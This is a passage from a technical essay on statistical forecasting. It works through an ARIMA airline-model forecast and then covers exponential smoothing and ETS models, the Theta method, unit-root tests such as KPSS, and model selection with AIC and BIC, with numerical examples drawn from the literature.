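$$\log \hat y_{\text{Jan 61}} = \log y_{\text{Dec 60}} + \log y_{\text{Jan 60}} - \log y_{\text{Dec 59}} - 0.402\,\varepsilon_{\text{Dec 60}} - 0.557\,\varepsilon_{\text{Jan 60}} + 0.224\,\varepsilon_{\text{Dec 59}}$$

The coefficient 0.224 is the product of the other two. The passenger totals for the three months are 432, 417 and 405. Without the errors, the forecast would be December's total multiplied by the previous year's growth from December to January:

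$$432 \times \frac{417}{405} = 444.8$$

The errors correct this figure for what was unusual about those months. Running the fitted model through the whole record gives errors of −0.015 for December 1960, −0.004 for January 1960 and 0.019 for December 1959. December 1960 was thus about 1.5% below its own forecast, and the model treats 40% of that shortfall as temporary. The three corrections to the logarithm are

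$$0.0060 + 0.0022 + 0.0043 = 0.0125$$

The forecast is therefore $444.8 \times e^{0.0125}$, or about 450 thousand passengers. The seasonal naive forecast would have been 417 thousand.

For a 95% interval, the analyst adds and subtracts $1.96 \times 0.037$ on the logarithmic scale and converts back, which gives a range of 419 to 484 thousand. If the errors are normal, converting the point forecast back gives the median of the possible outcomes. An analyst who wants the mean adds half the error variance before converting, as SAS does. Here that raises the forecast by only 0.3 thousand, but the difference grows with the horizon.

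### Parsimony and the role of the analyst

Throughout the cycle, Box and Jenkins told analysts to prefer the model with the fewest coefficients that still represents the series adequately, a rule they called parsimony. Each coefficient is estimated from the same limited data, and the estimation error carries over into the forecasts. For an autoregression with $k$ coefficients fitted to $n$ values, this multiplies the variance of the one-step forecast error by roughly $1 + k/n$. With 50 observations, two coefficients raise the variance by about 4% and ten raise it by about 20%. An extra term therefore improves the forecasts only if including it reduces the variance by more than estimating its coefficient adds.

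Mixed and moving-average models are useful largely because they need fewer coefficients. An MA(1) model with coefficient 0.8 is equivalent to an autoregression with coefficients 0.8, −0.64, 0.51 and so on, with the tenth still 0.11 in size. An analyst who fitted those ten separately would get noisy estimates and might never notice the simple pattern behind them. ProofWiki's *Principle of Parsimony* reproduces a similar example from the book, in which two parameters replace a long list of weights. The airline model uses two coefficients to produce correlations at four different lags. But Makridakis and Hibon noted in 1997 that hardly anyone had systematically tested whether choosing the simpler model improves forecasts.

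A program could handle parsimony alone, but Box and Jenkins did not think it could handle identification. O'Reilly's *Model Identification*, a chapter from the fourth edition, calls identification "necessarily inexact" because the kinds of model that occur in practice depend on how the physical world behaves, which mathematics cannot determine. At this stage the analyst does not yet have a precise statistical problem to solve and has to work from graphs and judgement. Computation also limited the search for a model. As late as 1982, Hopwood and colleagues based their preliminary search on pure autoregressions because these took little computation to estimate, and fitting every plausible mixed model would have taken far more.

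An analyst can also ask whether a model makes sense. Anderson first took I.C.I.'s daily share price changes to be white noise, but ended with a model that had a seasonal period of seven days. The model passed the checks, but the stock exchange was open five days a week, and Anderson admitted that the period was hard to explain. A sceptical colleague would probably have removed the seasonal term.

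Knowledge of the subject could also improve a forecast. Thompson and Tiao had built a complicated seasonal model for the number of telephones that the Wisconsin Telephone Company removed each month, and they suspected that the irregular calendar had made the model complicated. In *Note on a Case-Study in Box-Jenkins Seasonal Forecasting of Time Series*, Lauritzen (1974) replaced it with a simple rule that removals per weekday would be 5% higher than in the same month a year earlier. Over the 24 months from November 1966, the rule's average error was 4.7%, against 7.4% for the original model. Lauritzen had the advantage of working after the outcomes were public, but the rule used only a calendar and a growth rate, and a plot of autocorrelations does not show how many weekdays each month has.

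## Exponential smoothing: from an updating rule to a family of models

An expert could spend an hour on a Box-Jenkins model, which was not feasible for a warehouse with tens of thousands of items. Exponential smoothing, which dates from the 1940s and 1950s, suited such warehouses much better. After each new observation, it moves its estimate of the level a fixed fraction of the way towards the new value. Once someone has chosen that fraction, a clerk or a computer can repeat the calculation indefinitely without looking at a plot.

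Ledolter and Box (1976), in *Conditions for the Optimality of Exponential Smoothing Forecast Procedures*, described exponential smoothing methods as "fully automatic" and objected that this "discourages the use of the human mind" where it could help.

### Submarines, spare parts and paint

Robert Brown developed the basic idea of exponential smoothing in 1944 as an analyst for the US Navy. According to Gardner's (2005) review, *Exponential smoothing*, Brown was tracking submarines, and a mechanical device used the smoothed information to estimate a target's speed and aim depth charges. In the early 1950s he adapted the method to data recorded at regular intervals, such as the demand for spare parts. The Navy adopted it throughout its inventory systems because it saved storage. The simplest form needs only one stored number for each part, while a twelve-month moving average needs twelve.

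Charles Holt, also with Navy funding, independently developed a version for series with trends and seasonal patterns. He recalled in a memoir that he was responding to a widespread need to forecast sales product by product. His 1957 memorandum remained unpublished until 2004, and the method became known through Winters's 1960 paper, *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages*. Winters wanted weekly or monthly forecasts for up to hundreds of thousands of products, using only past sales. A model of customers' behaviour might have used more information, but someone would have had to build a new one for each application.

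Winters tested the method on sales of a cooking utensil, sales of paint in one colour and can size, and the number of cellars dug for prefabricated houses. It forecast more accurately than two conventional methods, and it needed less storage but slightly more computing time than the better of the two.

### Updating the level

Simple exponential smoothing takes a weighted average of the new observation and the old level:

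$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

where $\ell_t$ is the level after observation $y_t$, and $\alpha$ is a smoothing weight between 0 and 1. The forecast for every future period is the latest level. If the level is 100, the weight is 0.3 and the new value is 110, the new level is $0.3 \times 110 + 0.7 \times 100 = 103$.

Since the old level was also the forecast, the rule has an equivalent form in terms of the forecast error $e_t = y_t - \ell_{t-1}$:

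$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha e_t$$

The forecast was 10 too low, so the level rises by 30% of that, to 103. If the next observation is 98, the error is −5 and the level falls to 101.5.

Substituting the rule into itself shows where the name comes from:

$$\ell_t = 0.3\,y_t + 0.21\,y_{t-1} + 0.147\,y_{t-2} + 0.103\,y_{t-3} + \cdots$$

Each weight is 70% of the next more recent one, so the last ten observations carry 97% of the total weight. A larger $\alpha$ makes the level follow the data more closely, and with $\alpha = 1$ the method becomes the naive forecast. With $\alpha = 0$ the level never changes.

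Modern software chooses the weight that minimises the squared one-step errors on past data. Brown set it by hand and recommended values equivalent to an $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Ledolter and Box found no empirical or theoretical support for that range.

### Adding a trend

If sales rise steadily, the simple method is always behind. Holt's solution was to smooth the slope as well as the level:

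$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1})$$

$$b_t = \beta^*(\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta^*)\,b_{t-1}$$

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \ell_t + h\,b_t$$

The slope $b_t$ is a weighted average of the latest change in the level and the previous slope. The error is now $e_t = y_t - \ell_{t-1} - b_{t-1}$, and the first equation says that the level changed by $b_{t-1} + \alpha e_t$. Putting this into the second equation gives

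$$b_t = b_{t-1} + \alpha\beta^* e_t$$

so a single error corrects both estimates.

Suppose the level is 100, the slope is 2, and $\beta^*$ is 0.2. The forecast is 102, so an observation of 110 gives an error of 8. The level becomes $102 + 0.3 \times 8 = 104.4$, and the slope becomes $2 + 0.06 \times 8 = 2.48$.

The starting level and slope can matter as much as the weights. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, applied Holt's method to the 1,001 series of the 1982 forecasting competition. The organisers had obtained starting values by running the method backwards through the data, which often produced negative initial forecasts. Gardner and McKenzie fitted a straight line instead, and the mean percentage error for forecasts 18 months ahead fell from 48.3% to 24.8%.

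### Damping the trend

Even with sensible starting values, a straight line tends to overshoot at long horizons. Gardner and McKenzie's remedy was to shrink the slope by a constant factor $\phi$ at each step into the future:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \ell_t + (\phi + \phi^2 + \cdots + \phi^h)\,b_t$$

The updating equations also use $\phi b_{t-1}$ in place of $b_{t-1}$. With $\phi = 1$ this is Holt's method, and with $\phi = 0$ it is simple smoothing. For values in between, the forecasts level off at $\ell_t + b_t\,\phi/(1-\phi)$. Starting from a level of 104.4 and a slope of 2.48, the two kinds of trend give these forecasts:

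| Steps ahead | Linear trend | Damped trend, $\phi = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106.9 | 106.6 |
| 6 | 119.3 | 114.9 |
| 12 | 134.2 | 120.4 |
| 24 | 163.9 | 124.9 |
| Limit | none | 126.7 |

Damping limits the forecast error caused by a badly estimated slope. The error of 8 raised the slope by 0.48, and a linear forecast multiplies this increase by the horizon. Including the change in level, that one month's error adds 13.9 to the forecast for two years later. With damping, an error of the same size adds 6.4.

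Damping also allows for the possibility that the trend will end. *Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2011) interprets $\phi$ as the probability that the current slope survives from one period to the next. The slope then survives $i$ periods with probability $\phi^i$, and if the direction of any new slope is unknown, the expected growth in period $i$ is $\phi^i b_t$. Adding the expected growth for each period to the current level gives the damped forecast. Slopes last nine periods on average when $\phi$ is 0.9, but only one when it is 0.5. *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) considers it foolish to extrapolate a trend at all in the latter case.

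On the 1,001 series, damping made little difference one step ahead, but at 18 months it reduced the mean error from 24.8% to 21.7%. The median error fell only from 13.0% to 11.9%, so much of the gain came from avoiding very large errors. Gardner had developed the method while directing operations analysis for the Navy, where forecasts of demand for repair parts were too high. Linear trends led to what he called "ridiculous levels of inventory investment". Compared with simple smoothing, the damped trend cut the investment in stock by 7%, or $30 million. With the same investment, the Navy could instead have reduced the average delay in filling orders from 32 days to 26.

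Fitting the damped trend is also a way of choosing between simpler methods, because it turns into one of at least ten others when its three parameters take extreme values. When Gardner and McKenzie fitted it to 3,003 series from a later competition, the best parameters described a true damped trend in 43% of cases and Holt's method in 10%. In another 25%, they described simple smoothing plus a fixed initial slope that gradually dies out, a method nobody had proposed before. These shares depend heavily on the starting values. When those came from a line fitted to the whole series instead of its first five values, the damped trend's share fell to 28% and Holt's to 2%.

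### Seasonal factors

Winters's version keeps one more number for each month of the year. A factor of 1.2 for December means that December sales are usually 20% above the level. The method divides each observation by its factor before updating the level, and then updates the factor:

$$\ell_t = \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_{t-m}} + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1})$$

$$s_t = \gamma\,\frac{y_t}{\ell_t} + (1-\gamma)\,s_{t-m}$$

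$$\hat y_{t+h} = (\ell_t + h\,b_t)\,s_{t-m+h}$$

The slope equation stays the same, and the last line holds for horizons up to one year. If December sales are 132 and December's seasonal factor is 1.2, the seasonally adjusted value is $132/1.2 = 110$, and the level and slope become 104.4 and 2.48 as before. The ratio of December sales to the new level is $132/104.4 = 1.264$, so with $\gamma = 0.1$ the December factor rises to 1.206. If January's factor is 0.9, the January forecast is $(104.4 + 2.48) \times 0.9 = 96.2$.

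If the seasonal swing stays the same size as sales grow, an additive version subtracts the seasonal terms instead of dividing by them. The seasonal terms should add up to zero, but their sum drifts because the method updates only one term each month. Many users correct the terms from time to time. In his review, Gardner warns that correcting them without adjusting the level biases the forecasts unless users do it every period. If users leave the terms alone, the errors in the level and in the seasonal terms cancel out.

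### From a rule to a statistical model

An updating rule gives a single number for each future period, with no range around it. Many researchers in the 1980s also thought exponential smoothing lacked a statistical justification or was just a special case of ARIMA. John Muth had shown in 1960 that simple smoothing gives the best forecast of a random walk observed with noise. But this kind of model, which has two separate sources of error, did not extend to multiplicative seasonal patterns.

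In 1997 Ord, Koehler and Snyder found a simpler formulation with one source of error. For simple smoothing it is

$$y_t = \ell_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha\varepsilon_t$$

where the $\varepsilon$s are independent normal errors with variance $\sigma^2$. The second equation is the old updating rule. The first adds an assumption about how the data arise, and the pair is known as a state space model because an unobserved state, here the level, generates the observations. In 2002 Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, in *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods*, did the same for the whole range of methods then in their classification.

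Such a model has a likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are for given parameter values. Choose a starting level and a weight, and the first error is $y_1 - \ell_0$. This gives the next level, which gives the next error, and so on to the end of the series. With the best estimate of $\sigma^2$, the normal distribution then gives

$$-2\log L = n\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\varepsilon_t^2\right) + \text{constant}$$

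For simple smoothing, maximising the likelihood $L$ selects the same weight as minimising the squared errors. The likelihood is useful for comparing models of different complexity, where the squared errors alone would favour the larger one. An information criterion adds a penalty to $-2\log L$ for each estimated parameter, and a program can compute this criterion for every candidate and select the model with the lowest value.

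Using the criterion to select a model for each series does not guarantee better forecasts than using one good method throughout. Gardner's review compared published results for the 1,001 series and found that selection by the criterion gave a mean error of 17.6%, compared with 16.2% for using the damped trend on every series.

The model also provides prediction intervals. Each future error affects the observation in its own period in full and later ones through the level, so

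$$y_{T+h} = \ell_T + \varepsilon_{T+h} + \alpha(\varepsilon_{T+1} + \cdots + \varepsilon_{T+h-1})$$

and the variance of the forecast error is $\sigma^2[1 + (h-1)\alpha^2]$. With a level of 103, a weight of 0.3 and a $\sigma$ of 5, the 95% interval is 93 to 113 one step ahead and 89 to 117 twelve steps ahead. Some earlier writers had multiplied $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{h}$, which would give 69 to 137 at twelve steps. That is correct only for a random walk, where $\alpha = 1$. For models without a convenient formula, a program can simulate thousands of futures and read the interval from them.

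According to Gardner's review, however, Hyndman and colleagues' own intervals turned out too narrow on the data from two forecasting competitions.

### The ETS classification

The models go by the name ETS, for error, trend and seasonal. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* allows additive (A) or multiplicative (M) errors, no trend (N), an additive trend (A) or a damped one (A$_d$), and no seasonality, additive seasonality or multiplicative seasonality. That makes 18 combinations. Five of them correspond to the methods above:

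| Model | Usual name | Forecast $h$ steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ETS(A,N,N) | Simple exponential smoothing | $\ell_t$ |
| ETS(A,A,N) | Holt's method | $\ell_t + h b_t$ |
| ETS(A,A$_d$,N) | Damped trend | $\ell_t + (\phi + \cdots + \phi^h)b_t$ |
| ETS(A,A,A) | Additive Holt-Winters | $\ell_t + h b_t + s_{t-m+h}$ |
| ETS(M,A,M) | Multiplicative Holt-Winters | $(\ell_t + h b_t)\,s_{t-m+h}$ |

A multiplicative error is a percentage of the forecast. For simple smoothing, the model becomes

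$$y_t = \ell_{t-1}(1+\varepsilon_t), \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1}(1+\alpha\varepsilon_t)$$

Since $\ell_{t-1}\varepsilon_t$ is the ordinary forecast error, the updating rule is unchanged and the same weight gives the same point forecasts, but the intervals differ. With an error standard deviation of 5%, the one-step interval is about ±10 at a level of 100 and ±98 at a level of 1,000. When the two models have equal weights, we can distinguish them by their likelihoods but not by the accuracy of their point forecasts. In practice the fitted weights usually differ slightly, because fitting one model minimises squared errors, while fitting the other puts more emphasis on relative errors.

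In OTexts' *ARIMA vs ETS*, a program selects ETS(M,N,M) for twenty years of Australian cement production. The fitted level weight of 0.73 means the level follows recent production closely. The seasonal weight is almost zero, so the seasonal pattern stays fixed, with the lowest quarter about 9% below average. Relative errors are undefined when a forecast is zero, so only the six fully additive models are safe for data with zeros or negative values.

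### The overlap with ARIMA

Simple exponential smoothing produces the same forecasts as an ARIMA(0,1,1) model without a constant. That model is

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \varepsilon_t + \theta\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

With the future error at zero and the last error written as $y_t - \hat y_t$, the forecast is

$$\hat y_{t+1} = y_t + \theta(y_t - \hat y_t)$$

Now let $\theta = \alpha - 1$:

$$\hat y_{t+1} = y_t - (1-\alpha)(y_t - \hat y_t) = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\hat y_t$$

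This is the smoothing rule, with the previous forecast as the old level. In the first example, $\theta$ is −0.7 and the forecast is $110 - 0.7 \times 10 = 103$.

Holt's method corresponds in the same way to ARIMA(0,2,2), and the damped trend to ARIMA(1,1,2) with $\phi$ as the autoregressive coefficient. The additive seasonal methods have equivalents too, but according to Gardner's review, an analyst would be unlikely ever to identify most of them from plots. For monthly data, additive Holt-Winters is equivalent to a model with 13 moving-average coefficients, all determined by three smoothing weights.

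Seasonal smoothing without a trend is closely related to the airline model. By the formulas in SAS's *Forecasting Process Details*, a level weight of 0.3 and a seasonal weight of 0.1 correspond to moving-average coefficients of −0.70, −0.93 and 0.63 at lags 1, 12 and 13. An airline model with the same first two coefficients would have 0.65 at lag 13. This small gap matters at long horizons. With exactly 0.63, the moving-average side contains a factor $(1-B)$ that cancels the ordinary difference, so the forecasts repeat the same seasonal pattern every year, whereas the airline model's forecasts can continue a trend.

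Neither family contains the other. ETS models with multiplicative errors or seasonality, such as the cement model, are non-linear and have no ARIMA equivalent, though an ARIMA model for the logarithms can behave similarly. Every ETS model is non-stationary, so no stationary ARIMA model has an ETS equivalent. After a shock, for example, the AR(1) model with a mean of 100 forecasts a return to 100, while simple smoothing forecasts that the series will stay at its new level. ETS also cannot reproduce the irregular cycles in the model of Egypt's exports.

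Forecasters cannot use an information criterion to choose between the two families, because programs calculate the likelihoods differently for each. OTexts compares them on held-out data instead. On the cement series, the ARIMA model fitted the training data slightly better, but the ETS model had the lower test error, with a MASE of 1.05 against 1.15.

Ledolter and Box used the connection with ARIMA to criticise Brown's methods. Each method is optimal only for a narrow class of ARIMA models, and they saw no reason to expect real series to follow those models. Their main example was Brown's use of quadratic curves to forecast the daily price of IBM shares. Brown's one-step forecasts had a mean squared error of 187, against 92 for an ARIMA(0,1,1) model, and their successive errors had a correlation of 0.71. Box and Jenkins's residual checks would have revealed this correlation. But the better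 model was itself simple exponential smoothing, with a weight close to 1 because its moving-average coefficient was near zero. Brown's mistake was to choose the curve by eye and fix the weight in advance.

A narrow class of models also reduces the risk of choosing the wrong one. Gardner describes a simulation in which Hyndman generated series from an ARIMA(0,1,1) process and used an information criterion to choose between that model and a few close alternatives. The criterion selected the wrong model often enough that the ARIMA forecasts had significantly larger squared errors than simple exponential smoothing. The test favoured smoothing because the data came from the ARIMA model equivalent to it. But Gardner also cites several studies in which simple smoothing did well on data from other processes, including first-order autoregressions.

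### The Theta method

In 2000 Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos proposed the Theta method, which looked unrelated to exponential smoothing and won a large forecasting competition. It multiplies the second differences of a series, which measure its curvature, by a number $\theta$ (not the moving-average coefficient). With $\theta = 0$ the series becomes a straight line, $a + bt$, fitted by regression. With $\theta = 2$ the curvature doubles, giving the series $2y_t - (a + bt)$. The standard version extends the straight line, forecasts the second series by simple exponential smoothing, and averages the two forecasts. For seasonal data, the software described in R Documentation's *Theta method* removes the seasonal pattern first and restores it afterwards.

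The original paper explained this over several pages of algebra. Hyndman and Billah (2001), in *Unmasking the Theta method*, showed that the forecasts are those of simple exponential smoothing with a constant drift. The main step is to see what smoothing does to a straight line. On a long series, the smoothed value of a line lags behind it by $b(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. Let $\ell_T$ be the ordinary smoothed level of the data. The average of the two forecasts is then

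$$\tfrac12\left[a + b(T+h)\right] + \tfrac12\left[2\ell_T - (a + bT) + b\,\tfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right] = \ell_T + \tfrac{b}{2}\left(h + \tfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)$$

The intercept and the date cancel, so the forecast is the smoothed level plus a correction for its lag and a drift of half the regression slope per period. With a smoothed level of 103, a regression slope of 2 and a smoothing weight of 0.3, the forecast is 106.3 one step ahead and 117.3 twelve steps ahead.

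Holt's method gives the same forecasts if its slope is fixed at $b/2$. Like damping, halving the slope makes the forecasts trend less steeply, but they never level off. Gardner's review found no explanation of why half should be better than any other fraction. The Theta method's later record is mixed. It did much worse than the damped trend on a collection of telecommunications series, and *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) found it less competitive on data from an earlier and a later competition than on data from the one it had won.

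## The tests and criteria that replaced reading the plots

An analyst who builds an ARIMA model by hand uses plots to decide how many times to difference the series and how many autoregressive and moving-average terms to include. Automatic programs make the first decision with hypothesis tests and the second with a numerical score.

### Testing for a unit root

An AR(1) series whose coefficient $\phi$ equals 1 is a random walk and needs differencing. Statisticians say that such a series has a unit root. The test that David Dickey and Wayne Fuller published in 1979 regresses each change on the previous level:

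$$\Delta y_t = c + (\phi-1)\,y_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{l}\delta_i\,\Delta y_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\Delta y_t$ is the change $y_t - y_{t-1}$. The lagged changes, a later addition, absorb autocorrelation that would otherwise remain in the errors. The null hypothesis is $\phi = 1$, meaning that the level has no influence on the next change. The test statistic is the estimate of $\phi - 1$ divided by its standard error. Random walks often produce clearly negative values by chance, so the threshold for rejection at the 5% level is about −2.9, compared with −1.65 for an ordinary one-sided test.

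Short series rarely reach that threshold. The standard error of an estimated AR(1) coefficient is roughly $\sqrt{(1-\phi^2)/n}$. With a true coefficient of 0.85 and 50 observations, this is 0.075, so even an exactly correct estimate would give a ratio of $-0.15/0.075 = -2.0$. The test would not reject, and a program relying on it would difference a stationary series. With 200 observations, the ratio would be −4.0.

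Economists had used such tests to conclude that most economic series have unit roots. Kwiatkowski, Phillips and Schmidt, in *Testing the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity Against the Alternative of Unit Root*, objected that the tests keep the unit root unless there is strong evidence against it, so the data might simply be uninformative. Their own test, called KPSS after them and their later co-author Yongcheol Shin, reverses the burden of proof. It treats the series as a level $r_t$ plus a stationary error $e_t$, where the level may wander:

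$$y_t = r_t + e_t, \qquad r_t = r_{t-1} + u_t$$

The null hypothesis is that the variance of $u_t$ is zero, so the level is fixed. The statistic uses the running total $S_t$ of the deviations from the mean:

$$\text{KPSS} = \frac{1}{n^2 s^2}\sum_{t=1}^{n} S_t^2$$

where $s^2$ is an estimate of the variance of the deviations that allows for their autocorrelation. In a stationary series, positive and negative deviations soon cancel. The deviations 1, −1, 1, −1 have running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, whose squares add up to 2. The same four numbers in the order 1, 1, −1, −1 have totals of 1, 2, 1, 0, and the squares add up to 6. A wandering level produces long runs on one side of the mean and hence a large statistic. The test rejects stationarity at the 5% level when the statistic exceeds about 0.46.

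A program can choose the number of differences by repeating either test. The R function by Hyndman and Razbash differences the series until the KPSS test no longer rejects stationarity or, if the user selects the Dickey-Fuller test, until that test rejects a unit root. The R program auto.arima uses KPSS by default because its designers wanted as few differences as possible.

### When the tests disagree

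Because the null hypotheses are opposites, a short series often provides too little evidence to reject either. Amano and van Norden (1992), in *Unit-Root Tests and the Burden of Proof*, simulated this with the KPSS test and the Phillips-Perron test, a close relative of the Dickey-Fuller test. In one case, they used a stationary series with 50 values, an autoregressive coefficient of 0.85 and a moving-average coefficient of 0.5. The Phillips-Perron test failed to reject a unit root in 92% of trials, and neither test rejected its null in 63%. In those 63%, a program using KPSS would not difference the series, but one using Phillips-Perron would.

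Both tests can also reject their null hypotheses on the same series. Another simulated process was a random walk with a moving-average coefficient of −0.8, for which the best forecast is simple exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.2. Its level drifts so slowly relative to the noise that 100 values look stationary. The Phillips-Perron test wrongly rejected the unit root in 99% of trials. In 71% of trials, it did so while the KPSS test correctly rejected stationarity.

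The same test can give contradictory results. Meyler, Kenny and Quinn (1998), in *Forecasting Irish Inflation Using ARIMA Models*, applied the Dickey-Fuller test to 60 quarters of Irish consumer prices. For processed food, the test rejected a unit root in the logged prices but not in their quarterly changes. Differencing a series without a unit root cannot create one, so at least one result was wrong. The paper attributed the contradiction to the test's low power.

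Kagalwala (2022) warns in *kpsstest* that the KPSS test rejects stationarity too often when a series is strongly autocorrelated. The result also depends on whether the null hypothesis allows a trend. The tutorial *KPSS test* applies the test to a straight line with added white noise. The statistic is 0.05 when the null hypothesis includes a trend, so the series passes, but 2.10 when it includes only a constant level, so the series fails and a program would difference it unnecessarily.

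### Whether testing improves the forecasts

A wrong test result does not always harm the forecast. In *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, Diebold and Kilian (1999) simulated series with AR(1) deviations from a linear trend, using values typical of US output. They compared always differencing, never differencing, and following a Dickey-Fuller test. Following the test was at least as accurate as always differencing for almost all sample sizes and horizons. With 80 to 200 quarters of data, it was more accurate than never differencing when the AR(1) coefficient was 0.97 or more, less accurate at 0.9, and no different at 0.5.

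In Diebold and Kilian's comparison, differencing a series with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.99 was formally a mistake, but it gave better forecasts than the correct model for series of up to about 600 observations. Short samples tend to underestimate a coefficient close to 1, and occasionally the estimate exceeds 1 and the forecasts explode. Differencing avoids both problems. With a coefficient of 0.9 and a long series, however, it eventually doubled the mean squared error at long horizons. The Dickey-Fuller test therefore fails most often where unnecessary differencing does the least harm to forecasts. That weakens the case for replacing it with KPSS, at least for highly persistent economic series, though the comparison did not include KPSS.

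### Seasonal differences

For seasonal data, the program must also decide whether to take a seasonal difference, and the tests for this again have opposite null hypotheses. The Canova-Hansen test assumes under its null that the seasonal pattern stays fixed over time. The OCSB test, named after Osborn, Chui, Smith and Birchenhall, assumes a seasonal unit root, which means the pattern drifts as a random walk does. The HEGY test also assumes unit roots but tests each seasonal frequency separately, such as the yearly and half-yearly cycles in quarterly data.

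The current default in auto.arima is a measure of seasonal strength instead. The program splits the series into a trend, a seasonal part $S$ and a remainder $R$, and calculates

$$F = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Var}(S+R)}\right)$$

If the seasonal part has a variance of 9 and the remainder an uncorrelated variance of 4, the strength is $1 - 4/13 = 0.69$. The program takes a seasonal difference when the strength exceeds 0.64. Hyndman, Razbash and O'Hara-Wild report in *Number of differences required for a seasonally stationary series* that this threshold minimised the MASE of auto.arima's forecasts on data from two large forecasting competitions. The measure shows how large the seasonal pattern is but not whether it drifts, so the program will also difference a series with a strong, perfectly fixed pattern. The threshold is a rule of thumb and may be less suitable for series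 very different from the competition data.

For the Irish price index, the Dickey-Fuller test and the variance suggested a single ordinary difference, while the autocorrelations suggested adding a seasonal one. Meyler and colleagues forecast with both versions, and adding the seasonal difference raised the root mean squared error from 0.42 to 0.58 percentage points of quarterly inflation.

### Why AIC cannot choose the differencing

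The usual score for choosing between models, including ETS models, is Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty to the likelihood term $-2\log L$. AIC cannot compare models with different orders of differencing. *Facts and fallacies of the AIC* (2013), a post on Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, explains that likelihoods are comparable only if they refer to the same data, and differencing removes observations.

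The effect can be large. The airline model of the logged passenger totals uses 131 differenced values, while a model without differencing would use all 144. With normal errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, each value contributes on average

$$\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + 1$$

to $-2\log L$. For the airline model's $\sigma$ of 0.037, this is −3.8. An undifferenced model that predicted equally well would therefore have an AIC about 49 points lower, merely because it covers 13 more values. If the data were in thousands of passengers and $\sigma$ were 10, each value would contribute +7.4, and the same model would have an AIC about 97 points higher. A choice that depends on the unit of measurement cannot be sensible. Programs therefore settle the differencing first and use the criterion only for the remaining orders.

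### AIC, AICc and BIC

Let $k$ be the number of estimated parameters, including the error variance, and $n$ the number of values after differencing. The three common criteria are

$$\text{AIC} = -2\log L + 2k$$

$$\text{AICc} = \text{AIC} + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

$$\text{BIC} = -2\log L + k\log n$$

AICc, the corrected AIC, adds a further penalty that matters in short series but shrinks toward zero as the number of observations grows. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalises each parameter more heavily than AIC when there are eight or more observations.

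AIC is designed to select models that predict well. *AIC and Cross Entropy* explains that its target is the cross entropy, which measures how poorly a model's probabilities fit new data from the true process. Estimating $k$ parameters, rather than using their best possible values, raises the log-likelihood of the data used for fitting by about $k/2$ and lowers that of new data by about the same amount. The total gap is about $k$, or $2k$ on the scale of $-2\log L$. For long series, minimising AIC is equivalent to minimising the squared error of one-step forecasts on new data.

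If the true model is among the candidates, the probability that BIC selects it approaches 1 as the series grows. AIC lacks this property. Adding an unnecessary coefficient lowers $-2\log L$ by a random amount that approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. This amount exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 about 16% of the time, however long the series. It exceeds BIC's penalty 3% of the time with 100 observations and 0.9% with 1,000. On his blog, Hyndsight, Hyndman is not concerned by this difference because he does not believe that real series have a true model to find.

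The Irish price index gives an example of disagreement. After one ordinary difference of the logged index, Meyler and colleagues compared 64 models on 60 quarters. BIC was lowest for a model with one seasonal autoregressive and one seasonal moving-average term. AIC was lowest for a model with three ordinary autoregressive terms and a seasonal one. Converting their figures to the formulas above, and leaving out a constant that is the same for both models, gives:

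| Model | $k$ | $-2\log L$ | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA$(0,1,0)(1,0,1)_4$ | 4 | −651.0 | −643.0 | −642.3 | −634.6 |
| ARIMA$(3,1,0)(1,0,0)_4$ | 6 | −656.4 | −644.4 | −642.8 | −631.8 |

The two extra parameters improve the fit by 5.4. The penalty for them is 4 under AIC and 8.2 under BIC, so the larger model ranks first under AIC and the smaller one under BIC. Under AICc the penalty is 4.9, and the larger model ranks first by only 0.5.

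Such small gaps are weak evidence. If $\Delta$ is the difference between two models' scores, $e^{\Delta/2}$ roughly measures how much better the data support one than the other. Here that ratio is 2 to 1 for the larger model under AIC and 4 to 1 for the smaller one under BIC. The statisticians Poskitt and Tremayne proposed keeping every model whose BIC is close to the lowest, which would have kept four models of the Irish index.

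### Past fit against held-out errors

A program can also choose between models by forecasting data that it held back. It can then compare models with different orders of differencing, and use the horizon and error measure that matter to the user. With normal errors, AIC is based on one-step squared errors, so the model that minimises it may not have the lowest absolute or percentage errors, or forecast best a year ahead.

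Held-out selection needs far more computation. Meyler and colleagues evaluated forecasts from 24 successive starting points. Refitting all 64 models at each would have taken 1,536 fits instead of 64, so they did this only for the ten models with the lowest BIC. Held-out selection also leaves less data for fitting, and their first fit used only 36 quarters. On a monthly series with two years of history, holding back one year leaves a single seasonal cycle, which is too little to fit a seasonal ARIMA model.

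The bigger problem is chance. The residual variances of the two models in the table differ by about 9%. Suppose the variances of their forecast errors really differed by that much, and the errors had a correlation of 0.95. With 24 independent one-step errors, the difference in mean squared error would have a standard error of about 13%. Reducing that standard error to half the difference would take more than 200 quarters of held-out data.

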